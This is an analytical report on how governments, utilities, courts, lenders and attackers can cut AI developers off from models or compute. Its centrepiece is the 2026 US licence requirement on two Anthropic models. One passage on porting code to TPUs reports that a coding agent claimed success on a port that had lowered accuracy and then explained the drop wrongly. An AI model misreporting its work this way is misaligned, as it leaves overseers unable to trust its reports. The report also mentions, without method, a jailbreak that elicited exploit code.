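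Two weeks later, on 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. This method was simpler because Anthropic only had to know which organisation was requesting access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

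### What the government feared

In the letter, Lutnick wrote of a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to Freifeld and Shepardson's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Anthropic understood from conversations with officials that the jailbreak had prompted the order. An official said the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

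The jailbreak does not explain the ban on Mythos 5, because Anthropic had deliberately released that model with fewer safeguards to chosen partners. A dispute over those partners is a better explanation. *The Washington Post* reported that the government had approved 111 organisations for Mythos access and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. The *Post* also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, so the jailbreak may have been more the trigger for the order than its cause.

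The jailbreak looks modest. Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and all eight it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the Amazon report at Anthropic's invitation, thought the researchers had asked what any defender would ask.

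David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Kessler told Congress that officials had based the order on their own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call. S&P Global's account of the hearing includes no findings from him. Anthropic's test is better evidence because Anthropic named the models it compared, though it had an obvious interest in the result.

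The government had a better argument for asking Anthropic to pause. On 12 June officials had a warning from a company that knew the model well, and they thought Anthropic was dismissing it. A few days offline would have done little harm compared with a serious attack on a bank or power grid. A source close to Anthropic denied in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that the company had ever refused to fix anything. But a pause for safety would have applied to everyone, while the order left Americans free in principle to use the jailbreak.

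### Anthropic's objection, and what it agreed to

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, a power Amodei had proposed in an essay in June 2026. But in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published on 12 June, it objected to how officials had used that power. It had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. It wanted the law to set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It also argued that no developer could release a new model if one narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, because no one knows how to make a model immune to jailbreaks.

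By 16 June, talks in Washington had reached an impasse, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts had signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Lutnick allowed the partial return of Mythos 5 on 26 June and withdrew the whole licence requirement on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. Fable 5 came back the next day.

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick based the decision on three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

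In its own post, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that officials could test the models and their safeguards before release. It also promised to share news of serious jailbreaks quickly, and it offered staff and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Some of this continued work Anthropic had been doing for nearly two years.

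Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier wrongly flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so the settlement also inconvenienced customers.

Lutnick kept the right to bring the licence requirement back if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The firm's lawyers had represented Legion against the government, but their description of Lutnick's letter matches the passages that Baran reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

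### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI limited access to its next model at the government's request, without being ordered to. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (26 June 2026), it said it was starting with a small group of trusted partners, whose identities it had shared with the government. The company planned a general release within weeks and objected to such a process becoming the long-term default.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme that let developers show the government a new model up to 30 days before release, and it expressly disclaimed any compulsory licensing. But OpenAI received its request while Fable 5 was still offline, so it had good reason to agree. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

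### How allied governments reacted

Allies lost access along with everyone else. Britain asked the White House for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been discussing access to Mythos with Anthropic days before, but Brussels now had to negotiate with the White House.

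The European Commission responded that the controls should not be discriminatory (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Xinhua, *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut*, 2026). French leaders called for faster support for Mistral, the French AI developer. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) describes the episode as a step towards making such cutoffs normal.

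Some European lawmakers called the American power a "kill switch". Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, argues that nobody was targeting Europe. His view is supported by the fact that American users also lost access and that the American government quickly reversed itself. But a European hospital or bank that relied on Fable 5 would have lost it whatever the motive, and its own government could have done little to get it back.

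### The European power to withdraw a model

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many kinds of task, to restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's annual turnover were four times its revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, its maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

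The Act's duties for these models began in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, so it could not have used the power against Fable 5 in June. No use of the power since August 2026 is publicly known.

In a typical case, the Commission's AI Office would first demand documents from the developer. If these are not enough, or if the office suspects a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself after consulting a board of the member states. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by alerting the office. The office may then hold a structured dialogue with the developer, and the Commission can make any commitments the developer offers legally binding.

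The Commission can ask for a withdrawal without completing all of these steps first. The measure must be "necessary and appropriate". The developer has a right to know the reasons and to respond, and normally gets at least 10 working days to do so. In an emergency, the Commission can act first and hear the developer afterwards. The table compares this procedure with the US order.

| | US order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Commission's power under the AI Act |
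|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Hearing before it takes effect | None required | At least 10 working days, except in urgent cases |
| Who loses access | Foreigners everywhere, and in practice all users | Users in the EU |
| Penalty for defiance | Criminal and civil | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Published criteria for lifting it | None | None fixed, but the Commission can accept binding commitments |
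| Use so far | Once against a model, for 18 days | No known case |

A European withdrawal would be easier to confine. A developer can block a territory fairly well by checking internet addresses and billing details, though some users will get around the block. OpenAI did this in Italy in 2023, after the country's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' personal data. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks but stayed available in the rest of the world. The authority relied on privacy law, so European regulators could stop a model being served even before the AI Act existed.

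### Would owning the chips have helped?

Owning every chip and data centre it used would not have protected Anthropic in June, because the licence requirement applied to the models wherever they ran. Google DeepMind, which uses its parent's chips, would have had to obey the same letter.

Renting from several companies did not help either, because Anthropic had to withdraw Fable 5 from the platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as its own. A developer that falls out with one cloud company can move its model to another, but that would not have kept Fable 5 available.

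Lutnick named only Fable and Mythos, so Anthropic could move customers to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and serve them on the same machines. If he had named every Claude model, Anthropic would have lost most of its revenue at once while still owing its suppliers their minimum payments.

The order could also have slowed Anthropic's research, even though its training machines kept running. Many of its employees are foreign and use its models in their work. Rozenshtein warns that a control on the weights could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Anthropic's foreign staff did not get an exemption until 26 June, and it covered only Mythos 5.

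The government could stop Fable 5 so quickly because only Anthropic controlled it. If a developer has published a model's weights, anyone with enough chips can run a copy, and a letter to the developer can't stop those copies from running. Foreign developers are also harder to reach. Kimi K2.7, from the Beijing company Moonshot, was one of the models that reproduced the disputed results, and it remained available throughout the 18 days.

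## Who can cut the power or close the site?

When a data centre loses its electricity or a permit, its machines stop, even though the models on them are still legal. The opposite happened in June 2026, when Anthropic lost Fable 5 but every machine it rented kept running.

### How a large data centre gets its electricity

A large data centre usually draws power from the high-voltage transmission grid through a substation on or near the site, where transformers lower the voltage. Batteries supply power for the first seconds of a power cut while diesel generators start. Some operators don't install generators for machines that only train models, because a training run can restart from a checkpoint.

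The local utility provides the connection and often sells the electricity. A grid operator balances supply and demand across the region and can tell utilities to reduce consumption. US utilities generally have to serve customers in their area on published terms, so they can't disconnect a data centre over its tenant's politics. They can disconnect a customer that doesn't pay or has unsafe equipment, and in an emergency they can disconnect almost anyone. The utility's customer is usually the data centre's owner, so a developer that rents machines there may have no right to a warning.

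Under firm service, the utility plans to supply the full amount of power at all times, though storms and emergencies can still interrupt it. Under interruptible service, the customer accepts power cuts in agreed circumstances in return for an earlier connection or a lower price. Compute Forecast's *AI Buyers Should Ask What Happens During a Grid Curtailment* warns that a cloud company may have enough chips for all its customers but not the right to run them all at once. Terms can differ between halls on one campus, so a developer has to ask about the hall that holds its machines.

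Some data centres generate their own power, which makes them less dependent on the grid, but their generators need air pollution permits. xAI started running Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that Anthropic now rents, on mobile generators in July 2024. The site did not receive 150 megawatts of utility power until May 2025, according to the Tom's Hardware article *U.S. govt asks court to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against Elon Musk's xAI*.

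### When grid operators can cut a data centre back

According to Utility Dive, a winter storm in February 2021 left millions of Texas households without power while nearby industrial sites kept running. Texas legislators had that storm in mind when they responded to the growth of data centres with *S.B. No. 6* (2025). The law covers the grid run by ERCOT, the operator for most of the state, and creates three ways to reduce a large site's power consumption.

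| Method | Sites covered | When it applies | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnection by the utility | Sites connected at transmission voltage after 31 December 2025 | Firm load shed, when utilities cut off customers to save the grid from collapse | The utility confers with the customer where feasible |
| Order to run backup generators or use less power | New or expanded sites above 75 MW whose backup can meet at least half of their demand | After ERCOT has used nearly all its other reserves | "Reasonable notice" that an order may come |
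| Paid reduction | Volunteers using at least 75 MW | An expected emergency | At least 24 hours |

A 75 MW site could run about 54,000 H100 chips if each chip draws 700 watts and the rest of the data centre draws another 700 watts per chip. The state's utility commission may lower the threshold for the second method.

Disconnection is the harshest of the three. Before connecting a new site, utilities must have the means to cut it off. The exemptions cover certain critical industrial and natural gas facilities but not data centres as such. Utility Dive gives 75 MW as the threshold here too, but that clause of the law contains no such figure.

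Suppose a 200 MW data centre connects in 2027 with generators that can supply 120 MW. ERCOT could have it ordered to run them or cut its consumption. If the generators could supply only 80 MW, that order wouldn't apply, but the utility could still disconnect the site during firm load shed. An order to run generators doesn't override pollution limits, so a site whose permit allows no more diesel emissions would have to reduce its computing instead.

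The Public Utility Commission of Texas can also attach conditions to a new data centre that connects beside an existing power plant, such as requiring it to use less power during certain events. The commission adopted the procedure in *Net Metering Arrangements Involving a Large Load Customer*.

PJM runs the grid in 13 eastern states and Washington, D.C., including northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres. In 2025 it considered requiring some new large customers to accept interruptible service, but backed away after the industry objected. In January 2026 its board chose a plan under which new large customers either bring new generation with them or accept being cut back before other customers.

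The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) oversees interstate electricity transmission. In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked it to set national rules for connecting customers above 20 MW, with faster treatment for those that agree to let their power be curtailed. In December, FERC ordered the grid operator PJM to offer new kinds of transmission service to customers beside power plants, including services that PJM can interrupt. Under either approach, a developer could get its machines running sooner by accepting a grid operator's right to interrupt their power.

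The interruptions need not be long. Tyler Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the US grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand if the new customers gave up 0.25% of their potential consumption each year, or about 22 hours at full power. The average interruption in their model lasted less than two hours. A training run would lose little, but a service that answers users would have to move its traffic elsewhere, probably when electricity demand is high across the region.

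The clearest published figures for an actual reduction come from a 2025 trial in Phoenix, where the start-up Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 Nvidia chips by 25% for three hours by slowing or delaying less urgent work. The test was small and planned, so it doesn't show how well a campus of 100,000 chips could respond to a sudden order. Anthropic is also investing in systems that reduce power use at peak times, according to its *Covering electricity price increases*.

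Data centres have also disconnected from the grid on their own. In July 2024 a fault on a Virginia power line caused about 60 of them to switch to backup power almost at once, removing some 1,500 MW of demand. Operators had to reconnect them by hand. During a winter storm in January 2026, Wright used a federal emergency power to let ERCOT direct data centres and other large sites to run their backup generators. The federal government can therefore act without relying on the Texas law.

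### The lawsuit over Colossus 2's gas turbines

Under the US Clean Air Act, a major source of pollution needs a permit before anyone builds or operates it. If regulators don't enforce this, private groups can bring a citizen suit, and a court can order the owner to stop. The permit requirement could therefore be used to close a data centre that generates its own power.

xAI, now part of SpaceX, installed gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, to supplement the grid connection of Colossus 2, just across the state line in Memphis (Latitude Media's *Can Musk and DOJ win a shortcut for behind-the-meter data center power?*). In April 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP sued xAI and a subsidiary over 27 of them. It asked the court to stop any turbine without a permit, require better pollution controls and impose fines, according to Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power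 Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. Earthjustice is one of the two legal groups representing the NAACP.

On 6 May the NAACP asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines before trial (Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026)). By mid-May there were 57 turbines, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*.

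xAI's main defence was that the turbines sat on trailers and were therefore "mobile sources", which need no such permit in Mississippi, as MLex's *X Corp. moves to dismiss US case over gas turbines in Mississippi* (2026) summarised it. State regulators had accepted that trailer-mounted turbines could run for a year without one (Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI’s Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*). The NAACP replied that each turbine weighs 200,000 pounds and is more than 100 feet long. The federal Environmental Protection Agency had also noted in January that combustion turbines it regulates as stationary may be mounted on trailers. Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* (2026) considers this at odds with the government's later position in the case.

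xAI also warned that an abrupt loss of the plant would cause "catastrophic harms". Its chatbot Grok "would largely cease to function", and other AI services would suffer serious disruption, in court papers quoted by Benzinga (2026). The company has an obvious interest in making a shutdown look disastrous. But if the claim is even half true, the site's grid connection can't carry its normal load.

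The US government took xAI's side on 15 June. The Justice Department argued in *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) that enforcing federal law belongs to the president, so the government could end a citizen suit it opposed. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, testified that xAI trains versions of Grok for the military at Colossus 2, according to ESG Dive.

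The district court rejected the government's attempt on 19 October, shortly after a federal appeals court refused to pause the case (Earthjustice, *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court*, 2026). The Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking for a declaration that the department could end the suit (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

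On 30 October Judge Debra Brown refused xAI's request to dismiss the case. She held that the NAACP could sue, that citizen suits were constitutional and that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules (Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026)). She did not decide whether xAI had broken the law, but xAI has lost its main defence unless an appeals court reverses her.

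The turbines have not had to stop so far. The court scheduled a hearing on the injunction for 24 August, but Earthjustice's list of developments up to 30 October, almost six months after the request, includes no shutdown order. In July, the headline of 钛媒体's *SpaceX旗下Colossus数据中心遭关停令，450亿美元协议面临风险* announced a shutdown order, but the article describes only the NAACP's request. The article predicted that the court would probably order the turbines off until they had permits, perhaps after giving SpaceX time to comply.

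SpaceX's position improves with time. In March, Mississippi approved permits for a permanent gas plant at the site, and xAI expects to finish the plant in early 2027, according to DeSoto County News (2026). Once the plant is running, xAI could switch off the temporary turbines with little disruption. However, the NAACP (2026) and two other groups have appealed against the new permit, which covers 41 turbines, so the permanent plant could face a challenge as well.

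Fines alone would probably not stop the turbines. The NAACP seeks up to $124,400 for each day of violation. Anthropic agreed in May to pay rent of about $42 million a day for the two Colossus sites. Even if the court fined xAI separately for each of 57 turbines, the total of $7.1 million a day would be about a sixth of that rent.

### How Anthropic could lose machines over SpaceX's permit

If a court stopped the turbines, SpaceX would have to divide Colossus 2's remaining electricity between its own models and tenants such as Anthropic. If, for example, the site needed 1,000 MW and the turbines supplied 600, SpaceX could run everything at two fifths of normal power, keep Anthropic's machines on and halt most of Grok's training, or do the reverse. The published descriptions of the contract don't show who would get priority.

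Anthropic could do little about this, because it can't apply for the permit and is not a party to the lawsuit. It could ask the court for time to move its work, and it might claim damages from SpaceX. Supply contracts often excuse a supplier when a government order prevents it from delivering, but SpaceX would have trouble relying on such a clause if its own missing permit had caused the order. Colossus 1 would probably stay open, because it has utility power.

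As in the Parler case, the judge has to weigh the harm on both sides. The people living near the turbines have a strong claim. Earthjustice puts the plant's potential emissions at more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and the nearest homes are half a mile away. But a shutdown could harm Grok's users, the military and, indirectly, Anthropic's customers. Mississippi's governor, Tate Reeves, said it would also cause "immediate and substantial disruption to the state's economy". A court could avoid an abrupt cut by setting a deadline or ordering xAI to switch off the turbines in stages.

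The government was defending the power supply of a data centre to protect Grok, but Anthropic also rents machines there. Four months earlier, Hegseth had tried to cut Anthropic off from military contractors.

### New sites are easier to stop than running ones

A planned site needs land-use approval, environmental permits and a grid connection, and being refused any one of them can stop the project. The owner of a running site already has these approvals, and a government that withdrew them could face compensation claims and the loss of jobs and tax revenue.

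Greenidge Generation, which runs a gas power plant and a bitcoin-mining data centre in New York State, shows how hard it can be to close a running site. The state refused to renew its air permit in June 2022. Greenidge kept operating throughout its appeal, and in November 2025 it settled with the state in return for a permit with tighter emission limits.

Opponents have done much better against new projects. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of US projects that opponents blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. In August 2025 a Virginia judge cancelled the rezoning for Digital Gateway, a planned campus of up to 37 data centres, because the county had not properly advertised its hearings. But in Southaven the state approved xAI's plant even though, according to Floodlight, hundreds of residents came to a hearing to denounce the company's plans.

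A moratorium is a temporary ban on projects in general. Many towns and counties have adopted one. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed a statewide ban on large new data centres until late 2027, but the governor vetoed it.

The November 2026 elections have made state action more likely. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who won the governorship of Texas, campaigned for a pause on approving new data centres, according to IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026). Deutsche Bank analysts warned that SpaceX's building plans in the state could be delayed. A Texas governor has limited direct power over construction, but appoints members of the state's utility and environmental commissions as their terms expire. A general pause would probably need a new law.

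Delaying new sites can also hurt a developer at its existing ones. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued in November that if incoming Democratic governors slowed construction, SpaceX could use its exit right to charge Anthropic two or three times as much. His scenario would require several states to act at about the same time.

### When a data centre's owner defaults

If a data centre's owner stops repaying its loans, the lenders can try to seize the building, the chips or both. But they would normally want to keep a paying tenant, because the rent repays the loan. Tenants often ask lenders for a non-disturbance agreement, in which the lender promises to honour the lease if it takes over the building.

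An owner that files for bankruptcy under Chapter 11 of US law can usually keep operating while it negotiates, because the filing stops lenders from seizing its property. A utility also can't cut the power because of the filing unless about a month passes without a deposit or other assurance of payment. But the owner may reject contracts that lose it money, and the tenant's protection then depends on the type of contract.

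A tenant that leases a building can stay for the rest of the term and deduct from its rent the losses it suffers when the landlord stops providing services, but it would have to arrange its own power and cooling. A customer that rents computing power under a service contract normally has no right to stay, only a claim for damages alongside the other unsecured creditors. Anthropic has both types of arrangement, with a lease from TeraWulf and, according to the filing that Willison quotes, "Cloud Services Agreements" with SpaceX.

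Past bankruptcies suggest that sites already in operation usually stay open. Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner that also hosted other companies' machines, filed for bankruptcy in December 2022. It kept operating, left bankruptcy in January 2024 and later converted sites for CoreWeave's AI chips. Cyxtera, a data centre company that filed in June 2023, sold most of its business to the investment company Brookfield. A default on a half-built site is more dangerous for the AI developer, because the site earns no rent yet and lenders have less reason to finish it.

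### Physical attack

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon cloud data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and an Iranian strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from fire-fighting. It warned that recovery would be slow and urged customers to move their work to other regions.

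Cloud companies divide each region into separate groups of data centres, called availability zones, so that a fire or power failure in one leaves the others running. The strikes badly impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. Customers who had copied their systems across zones but not to another country were still at risk of an outage.

The sites provided general cloud services, and no major AI developer is known to have lost a training run there. A similar strike could matter far more to a developer whose machines are on one campus. OpenAI and its partners announced in May 2025 that they would build a one-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi.

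Attacks are less likely in the United States, but people have planned them. In 2021 the FBI arrested Seth Pendley, a Texan who wanted to blow up an Amazon data centre in Virginia, when he tried to buy explosives from an undercover agent. A court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

An attacker could cut a data centre's power without reaching the site. In December 2022 someone shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and about 45,000 customers lost power, some for several days. A data centre with generators could keep running through an outage that long if it kept receiving fuel. If an attack destroyed the data centre's main transformers, the outage could last much longer, because manufacturers can take two years or more to deliver large replacements.

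## How quickly would a cutoff take effect, and what could a developer do about it?

Most of the measures in the table can take effect the day someone decides to use them. They differ more in how much the developer loses and how soon it can recover.

| Lever and case | Who decides | Shortest notice | What the developer loses | Remedy | Time to reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension under standard terms (Parler, 2021) | Cloud company | None required; Parler got about a day | Everything at that provider | Court order or a new host | None; back online elsewhere after five weeks |
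| Exit from a negotiated contract (SpaceX and Anthropic) | Either company | 90 days, from January 2027 | Perhaps a fifth to a half of Anthropic's compute | Renegotiate or replace | Not used so far |
| Refusal to supply chips (TSMC and Sophgo, 2024) | Chip manufacturer | None | New chips only | Persuade the manufacturer | No reversal known |
| Entity List (Zhipu, 2025) | US government committee | None, except for goods in transit | New American goods | Unanimous vote to remove | Still listed |
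| Remote access rule (Chinese developers, 2026) | US Commerce Department | 90 days for existing data centres | Large rented clusters abroad | Licence for the data centre | Still in force |
| Sanctions (Nayara, 2025) | EU, then Microsoft | None | All Microsoft services | Lawsuit | Less than two weeks |
| Order to military contractors (Anthropic, February 2026) | US Secretary of War | None | Potentially machines from three hyperscalers | Lawsuit | 27 days, with no known loss of compute |
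| Licence requirement for a model (Anthropic, June 2026) | US Commerce Department | None | Two newest models, on every platform | Negotiation | 18 days |
| Loss of power or a permit (Colossus 2) | Utility, grid operator or court | None in an emergency | One site | Generators or other sites | Often hours for a grid cutback; lawsuit pending |

A developer can move much of its work if it has 90 days before a cutoff, but with one day it can use only what it has already set up elsewhere.

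### Copying the weights and restarting a run

Model weights are quick to copy. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model with 31 billion parameters, takes up 62.5 gigabytes, according to *Fine-Tuning and Serving Gemma 4 31B on Google Cloud TPU* (Kishnani, Goel and colleagues, 2026). That is about two bytes per parameter, so a model with 3 trillion parameters would take up about 6 terabytes. A connection carrying 10 gigabits a second could copy it in about 80 minutes.

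A training checkpoint is larger because it also holds running averages that the training method keeps for each parameter. At 12 bytes per parameter, a common figure, the same model's checkpoint would be 36 terabytes and take eight hours to copy. Training data and customers' files can run to petabytes, and one petabyte would take more than nine days to copy. Large developers have much faster connections, so copying should rarely delay them if the old provider still gives them access.

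Where the copies are stored matters more. Kishnani and colleagues saved a checkpoint about every 16 minutes to Google's cloud storage instead of the machine's own disk. Their run could survive the loss of a machine, but if Google had suspended their account, they would have lost access to both the machines and the checkpoints. Keeping a copy with a second company preserves access to the checkpoints, though it also gives thieves another place to steal the weights from.

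Restarting training on the same type of chip is routine. Meta did it hundreds of times while training Llama 3. To restart on a different type, the developer may first have to convert the checkpoint. Kishnani and colleagues had to write their own converter for a model roughly a hundredth the size of the largest ones, because the TPU software gave parts of the model different names and stored two of its matrices as one.

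### Rewriting the software for another chip

AI coding agents have made it much faster to move small projects from one type of chip to another. Sun, Uchôa and Assunção (2026), in *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents*, had Claude Code move ten research projects from Nvidia chips to Google's TPUs. The agent needed a median of 1.88 hours per project before the final run, and its fees ranged from $2 to $23. Eight of the ten projects kept the behaviour of the original code, with an average of 2.4 human interventions each.

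Of 70 attempts, 53 failed, and 26 of the failures produced no error message. Often the program ran but was extremely slow because the software kept recompiling the same calculation. A few failures changed the results.

The worst example appeared when Sun and colleagues spread one project over four chips. Training code often caps the size of each adjustment to the model so that one unusual batch of data can't change it too much. The original code applied the cap once to the whole batch, while the new version applied it on each chip and then averaged the results. This is probably why accuracy on a language test fell from 86.53% to 84.89%. The agent reported success, and when the researchers asked about the drop, it gave the wrong explanation.

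Each of the ten projects had an experiment that fit on a single small chip. A large training run spreads its work over thousands of chips, so there are many more places for such a mistake, and a developer in a hurry might train for weeks before noticing one.

OpenAI's experience with AMD is a better guide for a large developer. According to AMD (2026), OpenAI had the new Helios systems for several months to prepare its software before putting them into use. OpenAI had already worked with two earlier generations of AMD chips and had its own coding agent to help. If a willing supplier and an experienced customer need months, a frontier developer is unlikely to be able to move to an unfamiliar chip within a 90-day notice period.

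A developer that lost its usual machines could get its software running on other chips sooner if it accepted lower efficiency. *AXLearn* (2025) describes a training system that Apple built to run on chips from several companies. General-purpose tools often give the system reasonable speed immediately, but some chips need hand-tuned code for the best performance. The developer could start with the slower version and serve fewer users while its engineers improved it.

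Even a developer that already uses several types of chip can have trouble keeping its models consistent across them. InfoQ (2025) reported that in August and September 2025, a misconfiguration of Anthropic's TPU servers corrupted some answers from three Claude models. A separate fault in the TPU compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, affected a fourth model for almost two weeks. These faults occurred even though Anthropic had strict standards for making its models behave the same on all its hardware. Moving a lot of traffic to another chip at short notice would make such faults more likely.

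### Finding free machines

Spare machines were easier to find in late 2026 than they had been for years. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of Nvidia servers that sellers could not rent out. A surplus scattered among many sellers suits a developer that needs a few hundred chips, or a large developer that needs extra serving capacity. It is much less useful for a large training run, which needs its chips close together.

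Location can matter even for small orders. When Kishnani and colleagues wanted eight TPUs of a recent type, they found them in only one of Google's zones, in Asia.

The best evidence of how long a large replacement order would take is how long Anthropic has waited for its own suppliers. In April 2026, Anthropic expected its expanded deal with Amazon to deliver "meaningful compute in the next three months" and nearly a gigawatt by the end of the year. Amazon, as a major investor, had good reason to hurry. SpaceX must give the same three months' notice, so Anthropic would have to order a replacement almost as soon as the notice arrived. Anthropic got Colossus 1 much faster in May, but only because xAI had just moved its training elsewhere.

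Buying quickly is also expensive. Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter, up from 48 cents in the second, according to Cape Fear Advisors. It went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, as Rijo noted. Donation-matching charges of $2.0 billion explain part of the loss, so the adjusted operating margin is a cleaner measure. It fell from 19% to 15%, which the filing attributes mainly to short-term compute. Anthropic was adding capacity by choice, and a buyer that had just lost its supplier would have less room to bargain.

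### How the defences have worked in practice

Anthropic has spread its compute across more suppliers than most developers have. PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes told Morningstar that this gives it more room for error than a smaller laboratory, but not an "unlimited cushion". In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, 62% of companies that used Claude said usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% of those that used ChatGPT, according to the technology analyst Nick Patience. Some of those limits are part of cheaper subscription plans, but a company with plenty of idle machines would have less reason to ration them, so Anthropic probably couldn't absorb the loss of a big supplier without turning users away.

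To use more suppliers, OpenAI first had to loosen its contract with Microsoft. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's cloud work in late 2025, and its licence to OpenAI's models stopped being exclusive in April 2026 (Directions on Microsoft, 2026). By August OpenAI was also using or had arranged capacity, chips or sites from Amazon, AMD, Broadcom, Cerebras, CoreWeave, Oracle, SB Energy and SoftBank. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) explains the strategy mainly by performance and price, since a choice of suppliers helps OpenAI get good terms. That choice would also help in a dispute, but OpenAI still depends far too heavily on Microsoft and Nvidia to replace either quickly.

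OpenAI relied entirely on Nvidia chips for years, and it is now writing software that would let its staff use machines without worrying about which chips are inside, according to Digital Today. It has also designed Jalapeño, its own chip for serving models. OpenAI took nine months to go from the first design to one ready for manufacture, which it believes is a record for an advanced chip of this kind. Those nine months are three times the longest notice in the table, and they don't include the time to make the chips in quantity.

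A long contract helps a developer only while the supplier can't leave and can deliver. When Anthropic enlarged its SpaceX deal, the earliest date for giving notice moved from August 2026 to January 2027, according to Cape Fear Advisors, which gave Anthropic about five more months of certainty. Lambda, which has a $34.9 billion contract with Anthropic, missed a deadline for securing a building, and Anthropic may now end the contract, according to Patience. Ending it would free Anthropic from paying but leave it without the machines.

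Owning data centres protects a developer against a landlord or cloud company that changes its mind, and it let Sberbank keep its machines after the US sanctioned the bank. But an owner still depends on others for new chips, power and permits.

Cash can keep a developer solvent through a long cutoff. Anthropic raised about $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to Patience. Its operating costs in the third quarter were about $17.5 billion, so if all the money went to the company, it could cover more than a year of costs at that rate without revenue. An 18-day outage of every Claude model would cost it roughly $3.3 billion in sales, which it could easily afford. But its costs are rising, and it has about $70 billion of commitments due in the year to September 2027, which a government order against its models would not cancel.

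Lawsuits have sometimes worked within weeks. Anthropic got its injunction against the Pentagon 17 days after suing, and Microsoft restored Nayara's services two days after a Delhi court issued notice. Parler's request for an order against Amazon failed after ten days. The results depended mostly on whether the defendant was exceeding its powers. No statute authorized Hegseth's order and Microsoft's legal basis was doubtful, while Amazon was using rights that Parler had accepted. Even a developer with a strong case should expect to manage for two or three weeks without the court's help.

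### What several suppliers can still have in common

Anthropic could lose access to any one of Google's, Amazon's or Nvidia's chips and keep working on the rest. But TSMC makes nearly all of these chips, so spreading contracts among cloud companies gives a developer very little protection against a blockade of Taiwan.

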